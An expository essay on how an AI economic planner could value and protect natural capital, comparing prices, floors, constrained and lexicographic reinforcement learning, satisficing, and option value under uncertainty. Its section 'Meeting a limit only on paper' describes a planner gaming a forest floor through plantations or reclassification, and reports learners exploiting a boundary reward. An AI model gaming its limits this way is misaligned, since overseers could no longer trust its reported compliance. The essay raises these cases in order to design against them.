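Suppose a fish stock is worth 100 and grows by at most 2 per cent a year, while money earns 5 per cent. This meets Clark's condition, since 5 is more than twice 2. An owner who keeps the stock and sells only its growth earns at most 2 a year, while one who sells all the fish and invests the 100 earns 5. Keeping the fish would match that return only if their price rose by at least 3 per cent a year, so a rise of 1.7 per cent would not be enough.

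The owner in this example has counted the value of future catches. A supporter of weak sustainability might approve of the sale, since future people would receive 5 a year instead of 2 if the owner kept the money invested. An objector has to show either that the fish are worth more than their catch or that money cannot buy what future people would need in place of the fish.

Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, took up the first possibility. He found that extinction could still be the best plan for a public planner who counts benefits to consumers as well as profits. He then added the value of the living stock, such as genetic information for medicine and farming. Wheat in the American Northwest, for example, loses its resistance to rust within about five years, so breeders need wild varieties to develop new strains. Counting this value makes extinction less likely but does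 not rule it out. In the example above, living fish worth 100 would have to provide at least 3 a year in other benefits for the planner to conserve them.

*The economics of species extinction* (Fraser, Roberts and Brock, 2023) describes a more reassuring model by Bertram and Quaas. It includes several species, and extinction is never the best outcome once the planner counts the value of biodiversity. The paper also reports that many researchers doubt that hunting alone will often cause extinction, because the last animals cost so much to find. Clark's condition is also hard to meet. Struben's version of the whale example assumes a maximum rate of reproduction of about 10 per cent, so the discount rate would have to exceed 20 per cent.

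However, a species can go extinct without anyone hunting down the last animal. Fraser and colleagues discuss work by Timothy Swanson, who treated species as assets that compete with other assets for investment. If a plantation would earn more than a forest and its animals, the landowner may clear the forest, and the animals disappear with it. Some buyers also pay more for rare animals, which can make hunting more profitable as a species declines.

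Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, dropped the assumption that every animal is worth the same. If each extra animal caught in a year is worth less than the one before, selling a large stock all at once brings in much less money. A high discount rate then leads to extinction only if the stock is already small.

But Cropper found a case in which a low discount rate gives no protection. Suppose a herd cannot sustain itself below 200 animals. At 201 it grows so slowly that any worthwhile harvest is decades away, and a planner may gain more by selling the whole herd now. This holds at any discount rate above zero, as long as people can survive without the herd and catching animals is still profitable when fewer than 200 remain. Pricing may therefore give the least protection to the stocks closest to collapse.

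### If AI speeds up growth

Fast economic growth, which some forecasters expect from AI, would raise the discount rate and make nature's price rise faster. Suppose the discount rate is 1 per cent plus the growth rate of consumption, and nature shrinks by 1 per cent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.7 and growth of 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent and nature's price rises by about 1.8 per cent a year, so the planner in effect discounts nature at 1.2 per cent. If growth increases to 10 per cent, the discount rate is 11 per cent, the price rises by about 6.5 per cent a year, and the effective rate for nature is 4.5 per cent.

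A fish stock that grows by at most 2 per cent a year would be worth keeping in the slow economy, but in the fast one it would meet Clark's condition for liquidation if its price followed the rule. With an elasticity of 0.5, faster economic growth has the opposite effect, because the effective rate for nature falls from −3 to −11 per cent. Two planners that forecast the same boom could therefore treat the same stock in opposite ways just because their designers chose different elasticities.

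### Small changes and large ones

An accounting price gives the value of one more unit. Multiplying it by a large quantity is accurate only if every unit is worth the same, which is rarely true of nature. The table uses the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 on nature. For a given loss of nature, it compares the extra consumption needed to keep people's welfare unchanged with the amount calculated from today's price.

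| Share of nature lost | Extra consumption at today's price | Extra consumption people need |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 80% |
| 89% | 9.9% | 890% |
| 90% | 10% | No amount is enough |

The price is almost exactly right for the first 1 per cent lost, but for a loss of 80 per cent it gives about a ninth of the compensation people would need.

Adding up separate valuations can cause the same mistake. If a village has two wells and either could supply everyone, losing one does the villagers little harm. An appraiser who valued each well on its own would put a low price on each, and a planner that added these prices might approve a plan that destroyed both wells.

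Dasgupta criticises a 1997 study by Robert Costanza and colleagues that valued all the biosphere's services at about $33 trillion a year, when the world's yearly output was about $18 trillion. He points out that nobody would be alive to receive the money without the biosphere. Prices can help people compare slightly different states of the world, but people cannot use them to value the loss of everything that keeps them alive.

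A household can treat prices as fixed because its choices barely affect them. Dasgupta notes that a government cannot, since its policies change the accounting prices it uses to compare those policies. An AI planner that controls investment across an economy would also change these prices, so a fixed list of them would soon mislead it.

The planner could reduce this error by making small changes and recalculating the prices after each one. That would work for gradual losses if the planner had the right elasticity, but it would not help with a threshold the planner did not know about. In the earlier example, the fish could not withstand the yearly catch once the stock fell below 300 tonnes, yet at 310 tonnes the calculated price of a tonne of fish might still look ordinary.

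### Prices set by an AI system

An AI system can also set the prices that people face. Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated policymaker that sets the prices of several kinds of fish. The simulated fishers also learn how much effort to put into catching each kind. Fish left in the water reproduce, but unlike the wood and stone in the AI Economist, a stock never returns once the fishers empty it.

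Neither the policymaker nor the fishers start with any information about economics or how fish reproduce. The designers decide how much prices should promote sustainability, fairness, less waste, and the welfare of buyers and sellers. Danassis and colleagues compared the resulting prices with market equilibrium prices, at which supply equals demand. When fish were scarce, the policymaker was significantly better at sustaining stocks, with almost no loss on the other goals. A government could apply such prices by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price.

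These are not accounting prices, because the policymaker did not calculate what a living fish contributes to well-being. It protected the fish because its designers had made sustainability one of its goals. The tax planners of 2025 and 2026 described earlier use newer methods, but they tax income rather than price a living stock.

The fish in this experiment also recover unusually easily. If x tonnes remain after fishing, the next period's stock is

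x × e^(g(1 − x/S))

where S is the level at which an unfished stock settles and g is its growth rate. With g at 1 and S at 1,000 tonnes, a remnant of 10 tonnes grows to about 27 tonnes in one period. The model has no minimum population, so the policymaker can correct its mistakes as long as any fish remain. If a real stock had such a minimum, a policymaker learning by trial and error might discover it only by letting the stock fall below it.

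## Setting limits that output cannot buy off

If designers know roughly how small a fish stock can get before it collapses, they can give the planner a minimum stock size above that level. Research on critical natural capital can suggest where to set the minimum. Designers also have to choose how to enforce it, because some methods keep the stock above the minimum only on average, or let the planner go below it when the gain in output is large enough.

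### What a floor costs

The most direct method is constrained optimisation, in which the planner selects the highest-scoring plan that meets stated conditions. In the land example, where farmland (F) and forest (N) share 100 units, designers might tell the planner to maximise F while keeping N at 30 or more. It will then choose 70 units of farmland and 30 of forest.

Each floor has a multiplier, the amount the objective would rise if the floor were one unit lower. Here the multiplier is 1, because giving up a unit of forest makes room for a unit of farmland. The multiplier is zero if the planner would keep more forest than required even without the floor.

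The multiplier measures the output lost to the floor, which differs from the accounting price, the amount the forest adds to well-being. Suppose welfare is the square root of F times N, where F is farmland and N is forest. With 70 units of farmland and 30 of forest, one more unit of forest is worth about 2.3 units of farmland to people but replaces only 1, so the floor is too low.

### When a price gives the same plan

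Designers with full knowledge can often replace a floor with a price. Suppose farmers clear the best land first, so that F units of farmland yield a total harvest of 20 times the square root of F. A floor of 36 units of forest leaves 64 for farming, which yield 160. One more unit of farmland would add about 1.25, so the floor's multiplier, the price that could replace it, is 1.25 per unit of forest.

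Suppose the designers remove the floor and credit the planner with 1.25 for every unit of forest it keeps. The planner will clear land only while another unit of farm adds more than 1.25 to the harvest, so it stops at 64 units of farm and 36 of forest, as it did with the floor.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the general condition for this. If the problem is convex, the best plan under a limit is also a best plan under the right price. In this example, convex means that each extra unit of farmland adds no more than the one before. If each extra unit adds strictly less, that plan is the only best one at that price.

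In the original land example, returns do not diminish, because each unit of cleared forest always yields one unit of farmland. At a price of exactly 1, every division of the land scores the same, so the planner has no reason to choose one over another. Small errors on either side of 1 lead to opposite extremes.

| Instruction to the planner | Farm (F) | Forest (N) | Welfare (square root of F times N) |
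|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise F, with a price of 0.99 on forest | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise F, with a price of 1.01 on forest | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximise F, with a floor of 10 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Maximise F, with a floor of 30 | 70 | 30 | 45.8 |
| Maximise F, with a floor of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximise F, with a floor of 90 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

A floor that is wrong by 20 units lowers welfare by about 4 units, while a price that is wrong by 0.01 reduces it to zero. But a floor can still leave people worse off than if the planner had done nothing. The region started with 60 units of farm and 40 of forest, which gave a welfare of 49. Any floor below 40 or above 60 gives less than that, and floors of 10 and 90 do equal damage.

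The comparison also understates how well prices can work, because it holds the price fixed. Under this measure of welfare, the accounting price of forest is F divided by N, which starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when the land is evenly divided. A planner that kept recalculating the price would stop there, with the best possible result. But it would need the right formula for welfare, whereas setting a floor takes only one number.

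In some economies no fixed price will work. Suppose large farms are more efficient than small ones, so that F units of farmland produce a harvest of F squared divided by 100. A floor of 30 units of forest then gives a harvest of 49. A planner that prices forest below 1 would clear all of it, and one that prices it above 1 would farm nothing. At exactly 1, the two extremes tie with a score of 100, while the plan with 30 units of forest scores 79. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same pattern in a mathematical example, where every penalty below 1 leads a system to ignore the limit and every penalty above 1 leads it to overshoot.

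### When designers are wrong about costs

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator who is unsure of the costs should set a price or a quantity. Designers of a planner are in a similar position, because they must set the price or the floor before they know what farming will be worth. The planner then acts on what it learns.

Suppose designers want to keep 40 units of forest because they believe that, at this level, one more unit is worth 10, the same as the farming it would displace. They can set either a price of 10 per unit or a floor of 40 units. Farming then turns out to be worth 2 more per unit than they thought, so the first unit cleared yields farming worth 12. This value falls by 0.1 with each unit cleared and reaches 10 when 20 units of forest remain. The planner therefore clears forest down to 20 units under the price but keeps all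 40 under the floor.

The better choice depends on how quickly the remaining forest gains value as it shrinks.

| Rise in the value of forest per unit cleared | Best amount of forest | Loss with a price (20 units left) | Loss with a floor (40 units left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.025 | 24 | 1 | 16 |

Weitzman's general answer is that setting a quantity is safer when the benefits of protection change faster than its costs, and setting a price is safer when the costs change faster. If designers are wrong only about the forest's value, both methods do equal harm, because each price then corresponds to a known amount of forest.

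This result supports floors for stocks with thresholds. For the fishery that collapses below 300 tonnes, the value of another tonne jumps near that level, so a small error in the price could be disastrous. By contrast, climate damage depends mainly on the total carbon that has built up over many years, so slightly higher or lower emissions in one year change the damage only slightly. A tax on each year's emissions may therefore cost less than a rigid yearly cap, even if there is a good case for a firm limit on the total.

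### Training a planner to respect a floor

Designers who train a planner by trial and error usually cannot calculate the right multiplier in advance, but the training process can find it. The process raises the multiplier on forest whenever a plan falls short of the floor and lowers it whenever a plan exceeds the floor.

Suppose returns are diminishing, the floor is 36 units of forest, and the price starts at 1. The price rises by 0.01 for each unit below the floor and falls by 0.01 for each unit above it. The planner's first plan clears the whole forest, leaving it 36 units short, so the price rises to 1.36. The second plan keeps about 46 units, so the price falls to 1.26. The third keeps 37, which lowers the price to 1.25, and the fourth keeps 36. Designers need to run these trials in a simulation because carrying out the first plan would destroy the forest.

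Searching for a fixed penalty by hand takes longer than using a method that adjusts a multiplier as it runs. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, engineers wanted a neural network to work with half of its connections removed. They had to train it seven times with different penalties before one came close enough. The adjusting method can do it in a single run.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task that no fixed set of weights can specify. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If one region has a higher weight, the agent never visits the other, and if the weights are equal, it has no reason to divide its time evenly.

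Their solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent works. When the agent neglects a region, the weight on that region rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent will meet every requirement in the long run and come close to the best possible score, if some policy can meet all the requirements with room to spare.

However, the proof covers only long-run averages. An agent that patrols two regions can alternate between neglecting and attending to each, but the same pattern could wipe out a fish stock. Suppose a plan leaves 500 tonnes of fish in nine runs out of ten and 250 tonnes in the tenth. The average is 475 tonnes, above a floor of 300, but if boats keep catching 84 tonnes a year, the stock collapses in one run out of ten.

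A floor on a living stock should therefore hold in every run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty for breaking a limit achieves this. A large enough finite penalty can guarantee that the limit holds on average or with a chosen probability.

An infinite penalty gives every plan that breaks the limit the same score, so a planner that is already below the floor would have no reason to prefer a small shortfall to a large one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead. One can prove limits on how much reward a learner using this method loses and how far it breaks the constraint while learning, but not that it never breaks the constraint.

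### Putting nature first in a strict order

Designers can also rank a planner's objectives in strict order of priority, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes learners that maximise the first reward, then use the second only to choose among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. In general, there is no simple way to write such an order as a single reward.

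A planner that puts forest first and farmland second would keep all 100 units as forest. Designers can avoid this by setting a threshold, so that forest takes priority only until it reaches 30 units. The planner then chooses 70 units of farmland and 30 of forest, just as it did with a floor.

The two methods differ when no plan can meet the threshold. If a fire leaves only 20 units of forest and no more can regrow this year, a constrained optimiser finds no solution, while a planner with a priority order would keep the 20 units and farm the rest of the usable land.

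Strict ordering has been difficult to train in practice. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier methods were rules of thumb without theoretical guarantees, and that some failed to reach their goal. They propose repairs and a new algorithm, which they tested on standard benchmark problems.

### Holding everything else constant

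All these methods protect only what designers have listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a broader rule, under which an AI system must leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain for people, as long as the objective values the included attributes correctly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule resembles the version of strong sustainability that maintains physical amounts of nature, but it is stricter. Strong sustainability protects a forest because people need what it does, and usually allows the forest to grow. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule, the planner may neither reduce nor increase anything its designers left out of its objective, even if something else could replace it.

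In the land example, the rule would hold forest at 40 units and leave the planner with nothing to do, because the farm takes up all the other land. Welfare would stay at 49 instead of reaching 50. The rule can also preserve damage. If a city had already drained half of a swamp, a planner that held the swamp constant would keep only the remaining half, even if the water supply needed a larger swamp.

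Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by combining the rule with regular updates. At each step, people let the system give up some of the attribute they can most easily spare to gain more of the one they most want, while holding all the others fixed. Suppose a region has 70 units of farm, 20 of forest and 10 of housing, and welfare is the product of the three. People first let the planner trade farm for housing, which gives 40, 20 and 40, and then farm for forest, which gives 30, 30 and 40. Further rounds bring all three close to 33, the best possible division.

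The method works only if people know what they value most at each step and the system changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Nearly everything an economy does affects some species or stream, so a strict version of the rule might forbid almost any plan.

### Learners rewarded for staying within boundaries

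Researchers have trained AI systems to stay within environmental limits in a model of the world with only three quantities: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. The model tends towards either a "green" state, where excess carbon disappears while output and knowledge grow without end, or a "black" one, where the economy stagnates and depends entirely on fossil fuels. Each year the AI system can slow economic growth, make renewables cheaper, do both or do nothing.

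In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues rewarded learners for their distance from a carbon boundary and from a minimum level of output. Crossing either boundary ended the run. The successful learners acted early and forcefully. About three-quarters of their first 50 moves both slowed growth and made renewables cheaper.

In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) added several learners that share one atmosphere. Their model starts with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon, against a boundary of 345 billion. When six or eight learners all had the boundary reward, they reached the green state in more than 90 per cent of runs. When a learner with this reward shared the world with one that maximised output, the figure was 7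 per cent. A learner that maximised output on its own never reached the green state.

A good reward was not enough if a learner's economy escaped most of the consequences of its actions. Rudd-Jones and colleagues gave two learners the boundary reward but cut the climate damage to one learner's economy to a quarter of the normal level. That learner then behaved much like one that maximised output.

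These results show that boundaries can change what a planner does, but the model makes the problem easier than it is. In the model, clean energy can completely replace fossil fuels, and there are no forests, fisheries or soils that endless growth might damage.

The boundary reward is also not a pure limit, because it adds the squared distances from each boundary. On a scale from 0 to 1, a state 0.3 away from both the carbon and output boundaries scores 0.18, while a state 0.1 away from the carbon boundary and 0.5 away from the output boundary scores 0.26. Within the boundaries, a learner can therefore raise its reward by moving closer to the carbon boundary in exchange for more output.

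Another line of work uses the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a framework in which people use enough resources to meet their needs without crossing planetary boundaries. In a 2025 proposal, *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with machine learning*, Vrizzi and O'Neill suggested using machine learning to find policies that achieve this. They reported results later that year in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*.

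The test economy has one environmental stock, which stops regenerating below a tipping point, and one social indicator. A policy consists of a level of consumption and a level of efficiency, each between 0 and 1. Only about 9 per cent of policies reached the Doughnut, and these had consumption between roughly 0.19 and 0.38 and efficiency above 0.49. A classifier identified the successful policies with 97 per cent accuracy, though labelling every policy a failure would be about 91 per cent accurate. A separate learning algorithm reached the Doughnut step by step while avoiding bad states that the researchers had placed in its path.

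Vrizzi and O'Neill's score gives no credit for success on one indicator if the other is below its threshold. With equal weights, a result 0.3 above the social threshold and 0.1 below the environmental one scores −0.05, which is half the environmental shortfall. Once both indicators meet their thresholds, the score becomes an ordinary sum, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Vrizzi and O'Neill concede that this is not strictly consistent with strong sustainability.

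Their measure of success has a further weakness, because each indicator is an average over time. If the tipping point were 0.3, a stock that spent half the period at 0.8 and the other half at 0.1 would average 0.45 and pass, even though it had collapsed. They plan to apply their methods to COMPASS, a much larger model of the economy and the environment.

### Enough instead of as much as possible

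A planner that maximises output subject to a minimum level of nature will usually reduce nature to that minimum. In the land example, a floor of 30 units of forest leaves exactly 30, with no margin if the designers set the floor too low.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill and colleagues propose that AI systems should satisfice, by which they mean meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. Exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another. They argue that a system told to bring everyone into the Doughnut is much less likely to cause a disaster than one told to maximise GDP.

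Suppose a planner must provide at least 30 units of farm and 30 of forest. Any division from 30 farm and 70 forest to 70 farm and 30 forest is acceptable, and welfare will be between 45.8 and 50. The planner may miss the best plan, but its worst acceptable plan is as good as the one a maximiser would choose under the same floor.

Satisficing can reduce the loss of omitted goods but does not prevent it. A planner that needs more farmland to reach its food threshold may still clear a meadow that nobody listed. Once it has met its thresholds, it has no reason to clear more, whereas a maximiser would continue as long as there was anything to gain.

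An economist might object that stopping at "enough" wastes opportunities, because a planner that had already met its thresholds would not favor a plan that made poor people richer without harming nature. Designers could address this by setting the social thresholds high, or by having the planner offer people a choice of acceptable plans.

O'Neill and colleagues also support caps on energy and material use, partly because greater efficiency can increase total use. If a factory halves the energy it needs for each product, and its lower prices triple sales, its energy use rises by half. A cap prevents this, while a tax discourages it without guaranteeing any total. For AI itself, they suggest limiting computing power or the energy that data centres use.

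The Doughnut could also give numerical content to a broader principle. Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, call for developing and using AI "to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". Strong alignment has three criteria:

- AI should speed up the shift to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
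- People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and AI should not concentrate power.
- AI should support social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

The principle covers more than a planner's objective. A planner that kept every forest intact but let one company make all economic decisions would fail the second criterion. Gaffney and colleagues want governments to consider classifying AI systems as high-risk or unacceptable if those systems could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *AI and sustainability* (2025), their co-author Victor Galaz says AI's benefits will not materialise without more transparency, oversight and regulation.

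But Gaffney and colleagues describe alignment as a spectrum rather than a pass-or-fail test. That suits a principle for companies and investors. Designers of a planner would still have to decide which boundaries it must never cross and how to measure them.

### When no plan can meet the limits

The world has already crossed most of the planetary boundaries. If designers told a planner to keep carbon dioxide within its boundary from today, no plan would comply, so the proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues would not apply. A multiplier that rises with every shortfall would keep rising without ever producing an acceptable plan.

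Designers can solve part of this problem by limiting how conditions change over time instead of their present state. For the bay beside Kampala, they could close the gap of 300 tonnes of nitrogen a year described earlier by requiring the planner to cut the annual amount by a further 60 tonnes each year for five years. The planner could follow this rule immediately, although the bay may suffer lasting damage before the gap closes.

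Even a gradual path may not always exist. Wolf and colleagues found starting points in their model from which learners seemed certain to fail, because the economy was growing too fast for its knowledge of renewables and had to burn fossil fuels. Floors can also conflict, as when a region with 100 units of land must keep at least 70 units of farm and 40 of forest. Designers then have to state which floor to lower, or have the planner ask.

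### Meeting a limit only on paper

A planner can game a limit as well as an objective. If the floor specifies 30 units of forest, the planner could replace an old forest with a timber plantation of the same area. The measured area would still be 30 units, but the old forest's birds and fungi would disappear.

The multiplier shows how much a planner could gain by doing this. In the example with diminishing returns, the harvest is 160 with a floor of 36. If the planner could get 10 units of farmland classified as forest, it could farm 74 units and raise the harvest to 172. The more a floor reduces output, the more closely people need to check that the planner is really respecting it.

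Rewards for respecting limits can produce strange behaviour too. Rudd-Jones and colleagues found that, without discounting, some learners with the boundary reward would have scored more by never reaching the green state. They could collect rewards for longer by merely slowing a carbon-maximising rival. Discounting later rewards fixed the problem in this model.

One advantage of limits over objectives is that a planner gains nothing by inflating a measurement further once it has met the limit. If measured forest were part of its objective, it could always raise its score by inflating the measurement more. Designers can also measure the forest in several ways, such as area, age and number of species, so that a plantation would fail at least one test.

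### When protection costs too much

Strict priority can demand enormous sacrifices for tiny gains. If protecting a forest always comes before food, a planner would let any number of people go hungry to save one more tree. Requiring only a minimum number of trees removes this problem while the forest is above the minimum, but at the minimum the planner must still give up any amount of food to avoid losing a tree.

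Risk makes this worse, because almost every plan has some chance of pushing a stock below its floor. A planner that had to minimise this chance before considering anything else would spend without limit to reduce it from one in a million to one in two million. Designers can prevent this by setting an acceptable chance, such as 1 per cent, but they then have to defend the figure.

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, the economist who warned against "immoderate losses", proposed the safe minimum standard, a rule that does not demand unlimited sacrifice. In Richard Bishop's 1978 version, society should preserve a minimum viable stock of a species unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires conservationists to show that a species is worth the cost of saving it. The safe minimum standard instead requires those who would let the species disappear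 to show that saving it costs too much.

Designers could approximate the standard with a penalty that applies only below the floor. Suppose the floor is 36 units of forest, and the planner loses 5 points for each unit of shortfall. Another unit of farmland is normally worth about 1.25 points, so the planner doesn't clear forest below the floor. If a famine makes food four and a half times as valuable, the first unit cleared below the floor is worth about 5.6 points as farmland, so the planner starts clearing. It stops at 19 units of forest, where another unit of farmland is worth exactly 5 points.

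A floor that yields at 5 is simply a high price, but the price applies only when the forest is in danger, so it doesn't affect other decisions. The more serious problem is that if 36 units was a real threshold, the planner would have lost the whole forest while intending to keep 19 units of it. It would be safer for the planner to stop at the floor, report the cost and let people decide whether it is intolerable.

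### Who sets the numbers

Someone has to choose the limits, and science only partly determines them. Rudd-Jones and colleagues call their own choice of reward fairly arbitrary. If engineers or experts choose the limits, a planner may rule out the livelihoods of people who depend on the land because of a number those people never discussed.

O'Neill and colleagues answer that communities should decide together what is enough, for example through citizens' assemblies. They envision AI tools offering a range of policies consistent with social and environmental limits, and people choosing among them by direct democracy. Deliberation takes time. An assembly could also choose a floor below what an ecosystem needs to survive, so scientists would still have to explain what each limit would protect.

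Using prices does not avoid this choice, since somebody has to set them too. Ramirez and colleagues argue that it is easier to hold people accountable for a limit than for a price. Anyone can see that a government has weakened the protection if it lowers a floor from 30 units of forest to 20, but when engineers lower a penalty from 1.3 to 1.2, the change may have the same effect and look like routine tuning.

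### Floors with substitution above them

Designers can combine floors with prices. In *Some Links between Sustainability and Well-Being*, Qasim (2018) proposes limits for critical natural capital and free substitution between all kinds of capital within those limits, as long as total wealth does not fall. A country following this rule could sell its oil and invest the proceeds in schools, but it could not fund them by clearing the only forest that protects its water supply.

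The two parts of this mixed rule can compensate for each other's errors. The table shows welfare in the land example under three planning objectives. Welfare is again the square root of F times N, so only the last objective reflects what people want.

| Planner's objective | No floor | Floor of 10 | Floor of 30 | Floor of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 30 | 45.8 | 30 |
| F^0.8 × N^0.2 | 40 | 40 | 45.8 | 30 |
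| F^0.5 × N^0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The second objective undervalues forest, but under it the planner still stops clearing before it reaches a floor of 10. A floor of 30 partly offsets the error in that objective and does no harm when the objective is correct. None of the three objectives can make up for a floor of 90, because the floor keeps the planner from clearing land that people would rather farm.

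## Acting when substitutability is unknown and losses are permanent

To set a floor, designers need to know roughly how much of a stock people cannot do without, and for many stocks nobody knows this. Even for nature in general, the two main methods of measuring the elasticity of substitution between income and nature gave 1.7 and 0.4. Designers who want to avoid taking sides might give their planner the average, about 1.05.

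Using the average elasticity would bias the planner's valuation. In the earlier example, a forest service that arrives in 50 years is worth 53 today if the elasticity is 1.7 and about 700 if it is 0.4. If the two elasticities are equally likely, the service is worth about 375 on average, but a planner that uses the average elasticity would value it at 86.

### Why uncertainty raises the value of nature

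*Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* (Gollier, 2018) gives a similar example. Suppose consumption grows tenfold over a century while an ecosystem service stays constant. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the price of the service also rises tenfold. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that other goods can replace the service perfectly, so its price doesn't change, and a 50% chance that the elasticity is 0.5, so its price rises a hundredfold. On average, the price then rises about fiftyfold.

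Gollier's model has a single consumer, who gains less from each extra unit of consumption. The constant-elasticity formula combines the ecosystem service with everything else the economy uses, such as machines, labour and knowledge. Consumption and the service both grow at rates that vary randomly from year to year. Gollier then asks at what rate a planner should discount a service that nature is certain to deliver. When the elasticity σ is known, the answer is

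ρ = r − aβ − ½bβ²

where β is 1/σ, r is the risk-free interest rate, a is the average gap between the growth of consumption and that of the service, adjusted for risk, and b is the variance of that gap. When β is uncertain, the planner has to average the present values that result from each possible β.

The table shows a case without random growth, in which consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the service stays constant and the interest rate is 3 per cent. The service would be worth 100 at today's prices.

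| Years until the service arrives | Value now if β is 1 | If β is 0 | If β is 2 | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 23 | 165 | 94 |
| 100 | 38 | 5 | 273 | 139 |

The case where nature is hard to replace contributes most to the average, and its share grows as the horizon lengthens. The average values equal those a planner who knew β would get by discounting the service at 0.1 per cent a year over 50 years, or at −0.3 per cent a year over 100 years.

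When growth is random, a service that is hard to replace offers little protection against hard times, because it is worth most when people are rich and least when they are poor. Investors usually demand a higher return from such assets, which would lower the value of nature. Gollier proves that the higher expected price always outweighs this effect, so more uncertainty about β, with its average unchanged, always makes natural capital more valuable. News that changes the average can still make natural capital less valuable.

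This method can produce extreme values. In one calibration, Gollier assumes that beliefs about β follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each year the economy has a 1.7 per cent chance of a catastrophe that cuts consumption by about 30 per cent. The discount rate for nature is then about 1.6 per cent for services up to 41 years away, but −8.7 per cent at 45 years, which makes a service at that date worth almost 50 times as much as the same service today. As the horizon approaches 64 years, the value grows without limit. A planner that used these values would give up any amount of consumption for a hectare of wetland that would still be working in 70 years.

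The infinite value comes from the tails of the bell curve, which give some probability to every β, however large. The curve also gives a 2 per cent chance to negative values, which make no sense as elasticities of substitution between nature and other goods. If designers cap β, the discount rate stays finite at every horizon, but the cap they choose largely determines the value of distant services.

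### The value of waiting

Gollier's result concerns how much a planner should value nature. If a loss is permanent, the planner also has to decide when to act.

Suppose that clearing a forest brings a gain of 10, but there is a 0.2 probability that nothing can replace the forest, in which case clearing it also causes a loss of 30. Clearing it now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 4, on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose ecologists will soon find out whether the forest is replaceable. If the planner waits for the result, it can clear the forest if it is replaceable and leave it standing otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, on average, minus any loss from the delay.

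*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced this argument independently. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this.

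The value of learning differs from the value of waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as what learning adds if the planner waits. In the forest example, a planner that waited and learned nothing could still clear the forest later for an expected 4, so learning adds the other 4.

Now suppose delay cuts the gain from 10 to 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2. All of that value comes from learning, because without it the later project would have a negative expected value and the planner would drop it. But clearing now is still worth 4, so the planner should not wait. A planner that postponed a project whenever learning had some value would postpone too often.

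### When waiting does not help

In the original forest example, waiting avoids a net loss of 20 if the forest is irreplaceable, so waiting is worth 20 times the probability that the forest is irreplaceable, minus the cost of delay.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delaying a decision gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A planner that puts off clearing a forest to wait for a study nobody is doing, or for a measurement that cannot settle the question, will clear it later without having learned whether the forest can be replaced.

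The planner may also have to clear some of the forest to learn whether clearing is safe. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher instead assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Suppose a trial clears a twentieth of the forest, with a gain of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.3. With a probability of 0.8, the trial shows that clearing is safe, and the planner clears the rest for a gain of 9.5. The strategy has an expected value of 7.8, almost as much as waiting for information that arrives without any clearing. But a small trial would reveal little if the forest collapses only after losing half its area.

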